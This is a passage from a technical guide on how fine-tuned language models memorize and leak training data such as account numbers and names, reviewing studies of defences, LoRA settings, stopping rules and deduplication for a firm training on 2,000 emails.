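The differences between models are less reliable. In a second set of runs, the researchers gave each model the training settings that worked best for its tasks. At 10 repetitions, Llama recovered 69% of the values, and the other three models, including VaultGemma, recovered 94% to 96%. Gemma 3 1B recovered about 30% of the values that appeared only once, although this varied widely between seeds. A firm can't assume a model is safe because it did well in the matched runs, and private pretraining does not protect data added afterwards.

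The matched experiment also included two protected versions of training. Gradient clipping caps how much each example can change the weights in one step. With clipping, Llama needed 50 repetitions instead of 10 to recover half the values, and Gemma 2 needed 20 instead of 10. But at 50 repetitions, Gemma 3 recovered 83% of the values with clipping and 62% without it.

Differentially private training adds random noise to the clipped updates. At ε = 5, the four models recovered nothing, either in 9,600 greedy attempts or when the researchers drew ten samples per value. The models also became worse at their tasks. On sentence comparison, Llama's accuracy fell from 81% with clipping alone to 47% with noise, and VaultGemma's fell from 64% to 32%, which is about what guessing among three answers would give.

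In the runs with individually chosen settings, a membership test separated trained values from unseen ones almost perfectly for three of the models (AUROC above 0.96). In the matched runs, the test was little better than guessing at identifying which trained values the model would output (AUROC 0.54).

### Names that the model reads but never has to write

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested names that appear only in the model's inputs. They used three collections:

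- about 27,600 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, which the model had to classify;
- 2,041 German pathology reports, from which it had to extract facts about tumours;
- about 21,000 German hospital discharge summaries, for which it had to write a follow-up plan.

The researchers masked personal details in the follow-up plans, so the model never had to write a patient's name. They trained it for 10 to 25 epochs and stopped when results on held-out data no longer improved.

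To test for memorization, they gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether greedy decoding produced it. For the hospital records, they accepted near matches. On the discharge summaries, the 1B Llama produced one name before fine-tuning and one after. An easier version of the test also supplied the first letter of the name:

| Model | Names before fine-tuning (distinct names) | Names after fine-tuning (distinct names) |
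|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |

The rise from 25 to 91 names comes from a single seed. Four other runs of the same model produced 29 to 36 names, and none of the five runs produced more distinct names than the starting model. Even 91 is only about 0.3% of the total, which was about 30,000 names, given that the 6,000 the researchers set aside for one of their defences made up 20% of it.

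The starting models almost certainly never read these private records, so their matches must come largely from guessing, helped by the first letter and the surrounding text. Larger models begin with more matches because they guess better. Fine-tuning can lower the count by changing what the model tends to write. Across all kinds of personal detail, the 1B Llama's matches on the discharge summaries fell from 2,115 to 1,709, mainly because it stopped producing post codes, which had accounted for 591 matches.

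There was little new copying from the other collections either. On the financial documents, where invented names such as "John Doe" recur, matches rose from 3,402 to 3,601 while the number of distinct names fell slightly. Neither version of the greedy test recovered any names from the pathology reports, before or after fine-tuning. Prompts with other wording raised the count of names from anywhere in the discharge summaries to about 46,000, but the starting model produced almost as many, so the higher count can't be attributed to fine-tuning.

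### Four defences on the hospital records

Szep and colleagues compared four ways to reduce copying of names. The first is differentially private training. The second, UnDial, is an unlearning method that trains the model after fine-tuning to give selected names lower probability. The third applies the same penalty during fine-tuning. The fourth, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model after fine-tuning to prefer a passage with the personal details masked over the original.

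For the 1B Llama on the discharge summaries, these are averages over three to five seeds, using the test that supplies the first letter:

| Training | Names produced | Distinct names | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 14.0 | 0.719 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 0.701 |
| UnDial | 29.0 | 13.8 | 0.700 |
| DPO | 31.0 | 13.0 | 0.721 |

Excluding the ordinary fine-tuning run with 91 names, ordinary fine-tuning averages about 34 names. Compared with that average, differential privacy reduces copying by about 20%, UnDial by 15% and DPO by 9%. Including the run raises the reduction for differential privacy to 40%. No defence brought the average below the starting model's 25 names, and the number of distinct names hardly changed.

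The penalty applied during fine-tuning failed badly. In its one reported run on these records, the model produced 6,841 names. Szep and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between learning the task and suppressing the names.

The methods ranked differently on the 8B Llama. DPO reduced the names produced from 48 to 3, but the model still produced 50 with differential privacy and 51 with UnDial. On the financial documents, DPO reduced the 1B model's matches from 3,601 to 2,616, but accuracy fell from 87% to 79%. Differential privacy at ε = 6 left 3,563 matches and lowered accuracy to 75%. Szep and colleagues note that differential privacy limits the influence of each record, but a name may occur in many records. Adding DPO to differential privacy did not combine their strengths.

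### Why the two studies disagree about repetition

Repetition was the main cause of extraction in the experiments by Noor and colleagues, but Szep and colleagues concluded that it predicts extraction poorly. They plotted how often each name occurred in the discharge summaries against how often a fine-tuned 1B Llama produced it, and a straight line explained only 24% of the variation (R² = 0.24). The line's slope was about one extra output per 21 extra occurrences.

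Noor and colleagues repeated the whole training example, so the same words always came before the same phone number, whereas a doctor's name in hospital letters follows many different phrases. Those phrases also come before other names, so repeating the name does not teach the model one reliable continuation. The position of the name matters too. Names in the headers of the discharge summaries were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold.

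The training tasks also differed. Noor and colleagues trained the models to output the private value and then tested them with the same prompt. The models in the hospital experiment never had to write a name during training, and the test prompts did not resemble their training task. The hospital plot also included any name that matched one elsewhere in the dataset, so a model could add to the count by guessing common surnames.

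The hospital result is therefore weak evidence against an effect of repetition, but it shows that the number of times a name occurs poorly predicts whether the model will repeat it. The firm would get a better estimate by counting how often an account number follows the same words in text the model learns to write.

### A small dataset or many passes over it

Small datasets usually get more passes, so the effects of size and passes are easy to confuse. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned an 8B Llama on subsets of 256, 512 and 1,024 medical questions and answers. They gave the model the first 100 characters of each example and counted how many of the following words it reproduced without an error. Within 100 training steps, the longest match reached 70 words for the subset of 256 and stayed below 20 for the subset of 1,024. But at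 equal steps the smaller subset had received four times as many passes, so the difference could come from size, passes or both.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did vary them separately. They fine-tuned models on long worked solutions, with between 200 and 51,200 examples and up to 256 epochs. After training, they gave the model training text and measured how often its most probable next token was the correct one. With the total number of updates fixed at 51,200, Olmo 3 7B gave these results:

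| Epochs | Examples | Correct next tokens in training text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% |

Unlike in a prefix test, the model sees the correct text before every prediction, so this measure gives only a rough idea of the risk. If errors were spread evenly, a model with 84.1% accuracy would get 50 tokens in a row right in about one in 6,000 passages, a model with 92.2% in about one in 58, and a model with 98% in more than one in three. Real errors cluster in the hard parts of a text, so some passages are much easier to reproduce than these averages imply.

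When the number of epochs was fixed instead, dataset size made little difference. After 16 epochs, the model predicted its training text almost perfectly whether it had 200 examples or 3,200. The number of epochs therefore explains most of the effect in this experiment.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about size. They fine-tuned models on student essays containing personal details and on invented job applications and medical cases, then compared the models' scores for the private details with their scores for similar unseen records. On all three kinds of data, models trained on fewer examples memorized more of each one. This held over more than a tenfold range of sizes, both when training stopped at the lowest loss on held-out text and when it continued far longer. Their explanation is that in a smaller dataset each example gets a larger share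 of the updates and the model has less common structure to learn.

Both findings could be right. After 16 epochs, the measure that Kopiczko and colleagues used is close to its maximum, so it can't show much difference between datasets. It also averages over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked only at private details, which are hard to predict from the rest of the text. The evidence supports the view that the number of passes matters a lot and that dataset size probably has a smaller effect on rare details, but no experiment has settled how much dataset size matters for a few thousand emails.

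### When to stop training

Training for more epochs increases copying in nearly every experiment. In *Fragments to Facts* (2025), Llama 3 8B reproduced more content from 200 of its fine-tuning samples after ten epochs than after one. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorization kept rising until about ten times the epoch with the lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out text), then levelled off. Stopping at the lowest validation loss prevented much of the copying but not all.

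Validation loss is a poor warning that a model is memorizing rare secrets, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues showed in a second experiment. They trained on 2,000 examples, the same number as the firm's emails. In 1% of them, the answer was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the model could only memorize it. The other 99% asked for details that were in the prompt. A model trained on the 20 random-number examples alone reached its lowest validation loss after one epoch. With the ordinary examples included, validation loss kept falling for several more epochs, and the model trained on the random numbers again in each one, so it memorized them far more strongly. This difference disappeared when random-number examples made up 5% to 10% of the data.

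The same applies to account numbers in the firm's emails. The validation loss will mostly reflect greetings, product names and standard explanations, so it can still be improving while the model memorizes the numbers.

Tasks also differ in how many epochs they need. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), loss on held-out data was lowest at about two epochs and then rose, and new examples lowered it where further passes did not. After full fine-tuning on customer support, one of the tasks in the paper, Qwen3-8B scored 0.73 on a test of following instructions at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. Kopiczko and colleagues found that more epochs helped with long reasoning. Olmo 3 7B's average accuracy on hard mathematics and science questions rose from 17.2% after one epoch to 38.5% after 16, and gains stopped once the model had memorized its training text. A developer of a reasoning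 model may therefore accept copying that the firm has no reason to accept.

The firm can also watch for copying as it develops. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) measured how many short word sequences a model shared with its training passages after each of eight epochs. Passages that the model later reproduced verbatim generally overlapped more in the preceding epochs than other passages did. The firm could save the model after each epoch and compare the results, which takes little work with a dataset this small.

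### Model size and the task

Evidence conflicts on whether larger models memorize more. *Democratizing AI* (2025) trained models on 200 documents for up to six epochs. Models with 1 to 13 billion weights memorized less than 1% of the documents, while two 70B Llama models memorized 47% and 67%. The 70B models had memorized about 5% after one epoch. A 405B Llama memorized more slowly than the 70B version, probably because the paper used the same settings for every size.

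Borkar and colleagues also found more copying in larger models. Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the memorization rate grew in proportion to the number of weights raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the data, so a model 28 times larger would copy 4 to 16 times as much after one epoch. But *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* reports extracting an additional 36.8% of samples from a fine-tuned 3B model and 30.9% from a 15B model. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when they stopped training at the lowest validation loss. On the essays, the largest model memorized most when all sizes used the same learning rate and least when it used a lower one. A difference between two models may therefore come from the learning rate rather than their size.

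The task affects how much a model memorizes because it determines which outputs the model can work out without storing them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models to produce a code for each job applicant, calculated from facts in the application by a hidden rule. When the rule was easy, the model learned it and had memorized almost nothing by the time validation loss was lowest. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model linked the codes to the applicants' names instead. Whether the task is writing or classification seems to matter less. Earlier research had found more copying in writing tasks, but Szep and colleagues found the most name matches in their classification task, partly because the model could already guess so many of the names before fine-tuning.

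### Models trained on one person's data

Evidence is most limited for models adapted to a single user, since none of the studies above trained a model on one person's messages or notes. The closest datasets were small ones drawn from many people or sources, such as the 200 documents and the 256 medical questions.

These results suggest what to expect but don't give a rate. If someone trains a model on 300 personal notes for 16 epochs, the findings of Kopiczko and colleagues imply that it could predict most of the notes almost word for word. The writer's address and relatives' names would recur throughout the notes, but often after different words, so this case resembles the hospital letters more than the repeated phone numbers. Using the model privately exposes little, but sharing the adapter could expose the notes to everyone who receives it.

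### What to expect from the 2,000 emails

Suppose that 300 of the firm's emails each contain an account number that appears nowhere else, in a reply that the model learns to write. Over five epochs, the model trains on each number five times. This is between the three passes that a value appearing once received in the experiments by Noor and colleagues and the six that a value appearing twice received. The four models recovered between 0% and 9.1% of these values in the matched runs. At those rates, the firm's model would reproduce up to 27 of the 300 account numbers. At the 30% rate that Gemma 3 1B reached with its own settings, it would reproduce about 90.

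These estimates assume that repeating a value within the data has the same effect as training for another epoch. They also assume that the tester supplies the exact words that came before the number in training, which an ordinary user would rarely type. If the numbers appear only in the customers' messages and never in the replies, the hospital experiments suggest a much lower rate.

The risk is greater for customers who write often. A number that appears in ten replies gets 50 passes. In the matched runs, values with 30 or 60 passes were reproduced between 0% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. The rate is probably lower if the words before the number change from one reply to the next. The recurring paragraph gets 200 passes, and 150 passes led to recovery rates between 46% and 100%, so the firm should expect the model to reproduce it.

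For longer passages, two results give a range. Borkar and colleagues found a rate of 4.6% for the Enron emails, the highest among their six kinds of text. At that rate, the model would repeat passages from about 92 of the 2,000 emails. The rate below 1% for 200 documents would mean fewer than 20. The more templates the emails contain, the closer the result is likely to be to the higher figure.

Training for two epochs instead of five would reduce the passes over a unique account number from five to two, but the recurring paragraph would still get 80, so the firm would have to change the data to address it. With either setting, one run is not enough to measure the result, since changing only the seed moved the count for the 1B Llama between 29 and 91. A small sample of emails can also miss the worst case. Li and colleagues calculated that a sample of 455 from their 9,723 medical examples would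 be more likely to show a longest match of 8 words than the true maximum of 16, which is another reason to test all 2,000 emails.

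## Choose the fine-tuning method and training settings

The fine-tuning method determines which weights training can change. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. Output-layer-only tuning changes the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. LoRA trains small matrices added to the model. Prompt-based tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains a few vectors that the model processes before the user's text. A method that barely learns the task will also copy very little training text, so a fair comparison requires equal task quality. Researchers often judge quality by validation perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token on held-out text, where lower is better.

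### Training only the output layer

Fine-tuning only the output layer takes less computation than full fine-tuning and was common practice in 2022. Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, found that it led to the most memorization. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 for 20 epochs on Wikipedia text, newspaper text and 7,180 Enron emails. They also tried an older kind of adapter, which inserts small trainable layers into the model, in two sizes. To measure memorization they ran a membership test that wrongly flagged 10% of unseen passages. These are the results for Wikipedia text, at points in training where the perplexities were similar:

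| Part trained | Trainable weights | Validation perplexity | Training passages identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 124.4 million | 23.05 | 19.2% |
| Output layer | 38.6 million | 23.93 | 81.6% |
| Larger adapter | 7.1 million | 23.62 | 16.8% |
| Smaller adapter | 0.9 million | 21.75 | 15.2% |

The number of trainable weights can't explain this, since the whole model has three times as many weights as the output layer. The researchers suspected that the position of the weights matters, because the output layer directly sets the probability of the next token.

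They also planted 50 copies of a six-digit canary in the Enron emails. Its exposure was 10.8 bits with output-layer tuning, 1.4 with full fine-tuning and 0.8 with the smaller adapter. The larger adapter had the highest exposure, 14.5 bits, although it had looked safe in the membership test on Wikipedia text. One canary is weak evidence, but it suggests that adapters aren't safe at every size.

### LoRA and prompt-based tuning

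Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on scientific papers published after GPT-2's training. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 for 10 epochs, generated 1,000 texts from each model without a prompt, and ran a plagiarism detector on the texts. When each paper appeared 20 times in the data, more than half of the texts from the fully fine-tuned small GPT-2 contained paraphrased training text. With LoRA, the rate stayed near zero. Twenty copies over 10 epochs gave each paper 200 passes, as many as the recurring paragraph in the firm's emails.

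Full fine-tuning also gave the best task scores, so the methods weren't compared at equal task performance. Generating text without a prompt is a much weaker test of copying than prompting with the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Wang and Li found almost no copying with output-layer tuning either, but their version also trained the last two blocks, so it differs from the method that did so badly in 2022.

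Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, report quality and memorization side by side. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text, news summaries and a task that turns structured facts into sentences. Three of their methods were prompt-based. Prompt tuning trains vectors placed before the input, P-tuning generates such vectors with a small extra network, and prefix tuning adds vectors inside every attention layer. Each cell gives the AUROC of a loss-based membership test after five epochs (0.5 is guessing), followed by validation perplexity:

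| Method | Wikipedia text | News summaries | Facts to sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.89 / 9.03 | 0.82 / 4.45 | 0.90 / 1.54 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.79 / 8.27 | 0.72 / 4.51 | 0.85 / 1.52 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.48 / 11.04 | 0.52 / 6.34 | 0.62 / 1.98 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.48 / 7.96 | 0.53 / 4.24 | 0.58 / 1.72 |
| P-tuning | 0.49 / 7.59 | 0.53 / 4.16 | 0.63 / 1.64 |

On Wikipedia text and news summaries, prompt tuning and P-tuning beat LoRA on quality and left almost no membership signal. On the third task, LoRA had better perplexity and the prompt-based methods left a weak signal. Prefix tuning always had the worst quality, so its AUROC may be low only because it learned less.

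This table doesn't include full fine-tuning, which had an AUROC of 0.9999 in a separate run on Wikipedia text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also compares full fine-tuning directly with LoRA, on news summaries. When the test wrongly flagged 1% of unseen examples, it identified 99.0% of training examples after full fine-tuning of Llama 2 and 17.6% after LoRA. For the smallest GPT-2, the figures were 82.6% and 1.5%. LoRA therefore reduced the detection rate by a factor of 55 on the smallest GPT-2 but only 6 on the larger Llama 2.

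The newer studies agree with the 2022 result that small adapters leak less than other ways of changing the weights, and that output-layer tuning leaks more than LoRA. They contradict it on full fine-tuning, which they find leaks the most. The likely reason is that the 2022 table compares models of equal quality, while the newer comparisons mostly use models trained for the same number of epochs. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that full fine-tuning reached a low perplexity sooner than any other method, and that output-layer tuning took the longest. Full fine-tuning could therefore be stopped early at the same quality, but the model memorizes heavily if training continues.

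None of these studies ran a prefix test at equal quality, so nobody has measured the difference that matters most to the firm. LoRA does not reliably prevent memorization. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, models trained with LoRA output up to 100% of the repeated phone numbers and email addresses. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) also found memorization after 20 epochs of LoRA training.

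### How much an adapter can store

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured storage directly by training adapters on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, so each token carries 11 bits and the sequence 704. Nothing about random tokens can be predicted from general patterns, so any improvement on 704 bits must come from memorization:

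memorized bits = 704 − (−log₂ of the probability the model gives the sequence)

The researchers added this up over all sequences, counting negative values as zero, and increased the amount of data until the total stopped growing. On a model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trainable weight, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4, and prompt tuning stored 0.19. The smallest LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable weight.

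A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million weights, which could hold about 80 million bits (10 megabytes) by the researchers' estimate. If the firm's starting model has a loss of 2.0 per token on the emails, or 2.9 bits, all 400,000 tokens come to about 1.2 million bits. The adapter has room for nearly 70 times that. Even at rank 1 it would have room for four times as much, so a low rank doesn't make the adapter too small to memorize the emails.

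However, filling the space takes far more training than the firm plans. The larger of the Qwen2.5 measurements was taken after at least 16,000 steps, which for the 0.5-billion-weight model meant at least 320 passes over the data. A second experiment by Tan and colleagues, closer to ordinary fine-tuning, trained a rank-4 adapter for three epochs on 2,000 examples, some of which contained an eight-digit number that appeared only in the answer. The adapter stored 4.5 of the number's 26.4 bits when the number appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits when it appeared four times and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. With four appearances, the model trained on the number 12 times over the three epochs, and about 7.5 bits were still missing on average. That corresponds to a chance of roughly one in 180 of generating the number in a single attempt.

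Reinforcement learning stored none of these numbers. The model writes its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones, so it can't learn a number it never writes. On three-digit addition, where both kinds of training reached about 94% accuracy or better, reinforcement learning stored 57 bits specific to its training examples, while ordinary fine-tuning stored 193. To use reinforcement learning, the firm would need an automatic way to score email replies.

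Adapter placement also affects memorization. With about 37,000 weights, an adapter on the MLP layers, which process each token position separately, stored 3.06 bits per weight, while one on the attention layers, which combine information across positions, stored 2.03. On the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the figures were 2.27 for MLP layers and 0.53 for attention layers. Hou and colleagues found the same order with a membership test on the facts-to-sentences task, where AUROC was 0.73 with LoRA on attention layers, 0.78 on projection layers and 0.80 on both.

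### Rank and the length of a passage

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to recite text, and varied the rank r and the passage length ℓ. The drop in average loss followed a power law:

loss reduction = C × r^α × ℓ^(−β) + b

C, α and β are positive and depend on the model and the kind of text. The formula explained at least 98% of the variation for both ordinary text and random tokens. If b is small enough to ignore, the rank must be 2^(β/α) times as high to get the same loss reduction on a passage twice as long.

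The law describes average loss, which is a poor guide to verbatim copying. If a token's probability is above 0.5, meaning its loss is below 0.69, greedy decoding always picks it. But a passage with an average loss below 0.69 can still contain a token with a much higher loss. Greedy decoding may pick a wrong token there, and the rest of the passage often goes wrong too. In the random-token runs, a single position accounted for 28% of all first errors.

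Rank clearly affected how many short secrets the models could recite. In a test where they had to learn a phone book, with a name as the prompt and a number as the answer, ordinary fine-tuning gave these rates of exact recall:

| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 37.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 18.7% | 37.8% | 59.3% |

This training was meant only to make the model memorize the numbers, so the firm should expect lower rates of reproduction. The direction of the effect still favours a low rank.

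### The learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Tan and colleagues compared three rates on the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, with 1,600 random sequences and 4,000 steps. The adapter stored 57% of the content at a rate of 0.0003, 76% at 0.001 and 86% at 0.003. This is one set of runs, and the rates are higher than many people use on text. The effect can also reverse. An adapter on the attention layers stored nothing by the end of training at 0.003. Szep and colleagues saw a similar pattern on real text, where the 1B Llama memorized names in letter headers only at about ten times the usual rate.

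Most training runs lower the learning rate as they go, which changes when memorization happens. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, to classify bank customers' questions. They placed eight copies of each canary in the first, middle or last fifth of the run. With a constant rate, median exposure was 3.7 bits for early canaries, 8.7 for middle ones and 13.3, the maximum, for late ones. When the rate fell along a cosine curve, the order reversed, and late canaries had a median exposure of 1.3 bits, close to the 1 bit expected by chance. The last passes over an email therefore add little memorization if the rate has almost reached zero.

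### Which tokens the loss covers

By default, training lowers the loss on every token in an example, so a model trained on customer messages and replies learns to write both. Most instruction fine-tuning instead computes the loss only on the reply, so the model still processes the message but isn't trained to predict it.

Computing the loss only on responses reduces copying of training inputs but does not eliminate it. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), this method lowered near-verbatim extraction of training questions from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on both datasets tested. It did not remove the leakage caused by deliberate poisoning of the training.

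For text inside the reply, the risk depends on whether the input already shows the answer, as in the email-rewriting experiments in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. The bank experiment tested this on a realistic task, using 64 canaries that each required the model to output an invented customer's name and four-digit reference number. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances when the customer's question contained the number, but exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the number was blanked out. Fine-tuning also raised classification accuracy from 56% to over 91%, so the model was learning its task.

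Memorization fell in between for numbers that the model had to work out from the input. The researchers encoded the digits of some codes in binary or as a chain of fruit names, and the model memorized more when the codes were harder to decode. The risk of memorization is therefore low for a reply that quotes an account number from the message and high for one that contains a number looked up in another system.

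Memorization can occur even when the risk is low. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models to copy an invented applicant's email, phone number and address from a file in the prompt, computing the loss only on the copied details. They still measured some memorization when they tested the models without the file.

### When to stop

Mireshghallah and colleagues found three phases in fine-tuning. At first, validation perplexity falls while memorization rises. Perplexity then levels off, but a membership test keeps identifying more training passages. Finally, perplexity rises because the model is overfitting. A developer who waits for overfitting before stopping trains through the whole middle phase, in which the model memorizes more text without improving its validation perplexity.

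In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed turn the overlap in short word sequences, described earlier, into a stopping rule. They count sequences of four, five and six tokens, and stop training when the model's output contains on average more than 20% of those in the true continuations. They tried this with full fine-tuning on up to 5,000 examples for eight epochs, and compared it with two changes to the loss. One penalizes the model for becoming much more confident about short sequences than the starting model was. The other is the goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of training. These are averages over six models with 2.8 to 70 billion weights, using an exact match on 20 tokens:

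| Safeguard | Passages reproduced | Drop in task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | – |
| Stop at 20% overlap | 8.3% | 7.8 points |
| Penalty on short sequences | 5.5% | 5.0 points |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1% | 5.2 points |

Stopping early more than halved the copying but reduced quality the most. Slack and Al Moubayed call the loss minimal, though a 7.8-point drop could easily make a model useless for its purpose. Stopping at the best validation perplexity left much more copying than stopping by the overlap rule or at the best task score.

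### The goldfish loss

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a training loss that leaves out one token in every k, on average. The model still gets the dropped token as context for the words after it, but is never trained to predict it. When the model later generates the passage, it may get that token wrong, and an error there usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

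Whether a token is dropped from the loss depends on a hash, a fixed calculation on the 13 tokens before it. The same token is therefore dropped in every epoch and in every copy of a passage. Dropping tokens at random would fail, because a token left out of the loss in one epoch would be included in the next.

After 100 epochs of ordinary training on 100 Wikipedia articles, Llama 2 7B could recite 84 of them. With the goldfish loss at k = 4, it could recite none. In a separate test with documents repeated 50 times, 81% of the recitations first went wrong at a token dropped from the loss. *Democratizing AI* reports that, with k = 2, models of up to 405 billion weights copied training text at close to the rate for unseen text.

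How well it works depends on how easy the dropped tokens are to guess. Suppose the model gives each trained token a probability of 0.999 and each dropped token a probability q. With k = 4, a 50-token passage has a probability of

0.999^37.5 × q^12.5

At q = 0.5, the chance of verbatim reproduction is about one in 6,000. At q = 0.95 it is 51%, so the goldfish loss does little to stop the model from reproducing a stock phrase it could have guessed anyway. Dropping fewer tokens also protects short passages less. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports good results on 500-token continuations with only 2% of tokens dropped, but at that rate 36% of 50-token passages would contain no dropped tokens.

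Hans and colleagues don't guarantee that their masking method prevents verbatim reproduction. A membership test still identified over 60% of training documents with only 0.1% false positives. Near-copies of a passage with slightly different wording can also get different masks, so the model may learn the whole text from them together. At k = 4, training needs a third more text to supply the same number of tokens to the loss.

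### Settings for the 2,000 emails

The firm could try prompt tuning first. Twenty trained vectors in an 8-billion-weight model hold about 82,000 numbers. At 0.19 bits each, they could store around 16,000 bits, or 1.4% of the emails' content. That is still more than the 6,000 bits in 300 six-digit account numbers, so the firm would have to test for those. If the replies aren't good enough, it can move to LoRA with these settings:

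| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Adapter | LoRA on the attention layers, rank 4, scaling factor 4, dropout 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001, falling to zero along a cosine curve |
| Epochs | At most two, saving the model every half epoch |
| Loss | Reply tokens only, without account numbers |
| Goldfish loss | Off in the first run |

Lowering the adapter's rank to 4 has little effect on task performance. When Wang and Li fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 with ranks from 4 to 32, the ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the reference text, stayed between 0.577 and 0.592. The phone-book test suggests that rank 4 stores at most half as many secrets as rank 16. Adapters on attention layers store less than adapters on MLP layers, but they may also learn the task less well. If they do, the firm should add the MLP layers before raising the rank. The scaling factor multiplies the adapter's effect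 on the model. Wang and Li found that raising it alone made test scores worse and pushed a few outputs close to training text. They also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the adapter during training, reduced the similarity with little downside.

Tan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for ordinary fine-tuning with a rank-4 adapter. If the model hasn't learned the firm's style after two epochs, it's reasonable to try a slightly higher rate, but the firm should compare the copying as well as the replies. Adding epochs would increase copying more, since each one repeats the recurring paragraph another 40 times. Gradient clipping can't replace these choices, since it increased copying in one of the earlier experiments.

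To decide when to stop, the firm scores each saved model on its replies to held-out messages and takes the earliest one that is good enough. It shouldn't use the 20% overlap rule unchanged, because emails share so many stock phrases that the starting model might already score 15%. The firm should also measure overlap on the reference emails, and stop when overlap on the training emails starts to exceed it.

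The firm should exclude the digits of account numbers from the loss every time, because the goldfish loss drops only one token in four. If the tokenizer splits six digits into two tokens, the chance that neither is dropped is (3/4)², or 56%. With the digits always excluded, the model gets no training in writing any customer's number, so when a reply needs one, it will copy a number from the prompt or make one up. The firm should therefore put the correct number in the prompt for those replies.

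The goldfish loss would mainly affect the recurring paragraph. If that paragraph is a standard notice, the firm probably wants the model to reproduce it exactly. If the prefix test finds other long passages that the starting model couldn't complete, the firm can turn on the goldfish loss with k = 4, though two epochs would then train on only as many tokens as one and a half epochs without it.

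## Remove duplicates and high-risk records from the dataset

A lower adapter rank and fewer epochs limit how much the model stores from the emails. The firm can also remove repeated text, so that the model trains on it fewer times, and mask or drop the records most likely to leak.

### Why models copy repeated text more

Each copy of a passage produces updates that raise the probability of the same tokens after the same beginning, so a duplicated passage gets more of these updates in every epoch than a unique one.

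The first large measurements of how deduplication affects copying came from pretraining. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 61,000 times in C4, a web collection whose makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. They trained one model with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and two more on deduplicated versions, then had each generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. In the original model's output, 1.9% of tokens belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The rates for the two models trained on deduplicated data were 0.14% and 0.19%, and both models predicted unseen text at least as well as the original.

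In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022), models generated a sequence that appeared 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Training for twice as many epochs only tripled verbatim copying. If that pattern held, ten times as many epochs would raise it about 40-fold. One likely reason repetition in the data had a larger effect than extra epochs is that text repeated often on the web tends to be formulaic and easy to learn, so the repetition itself may explain only part of the 1,000-fold difference.

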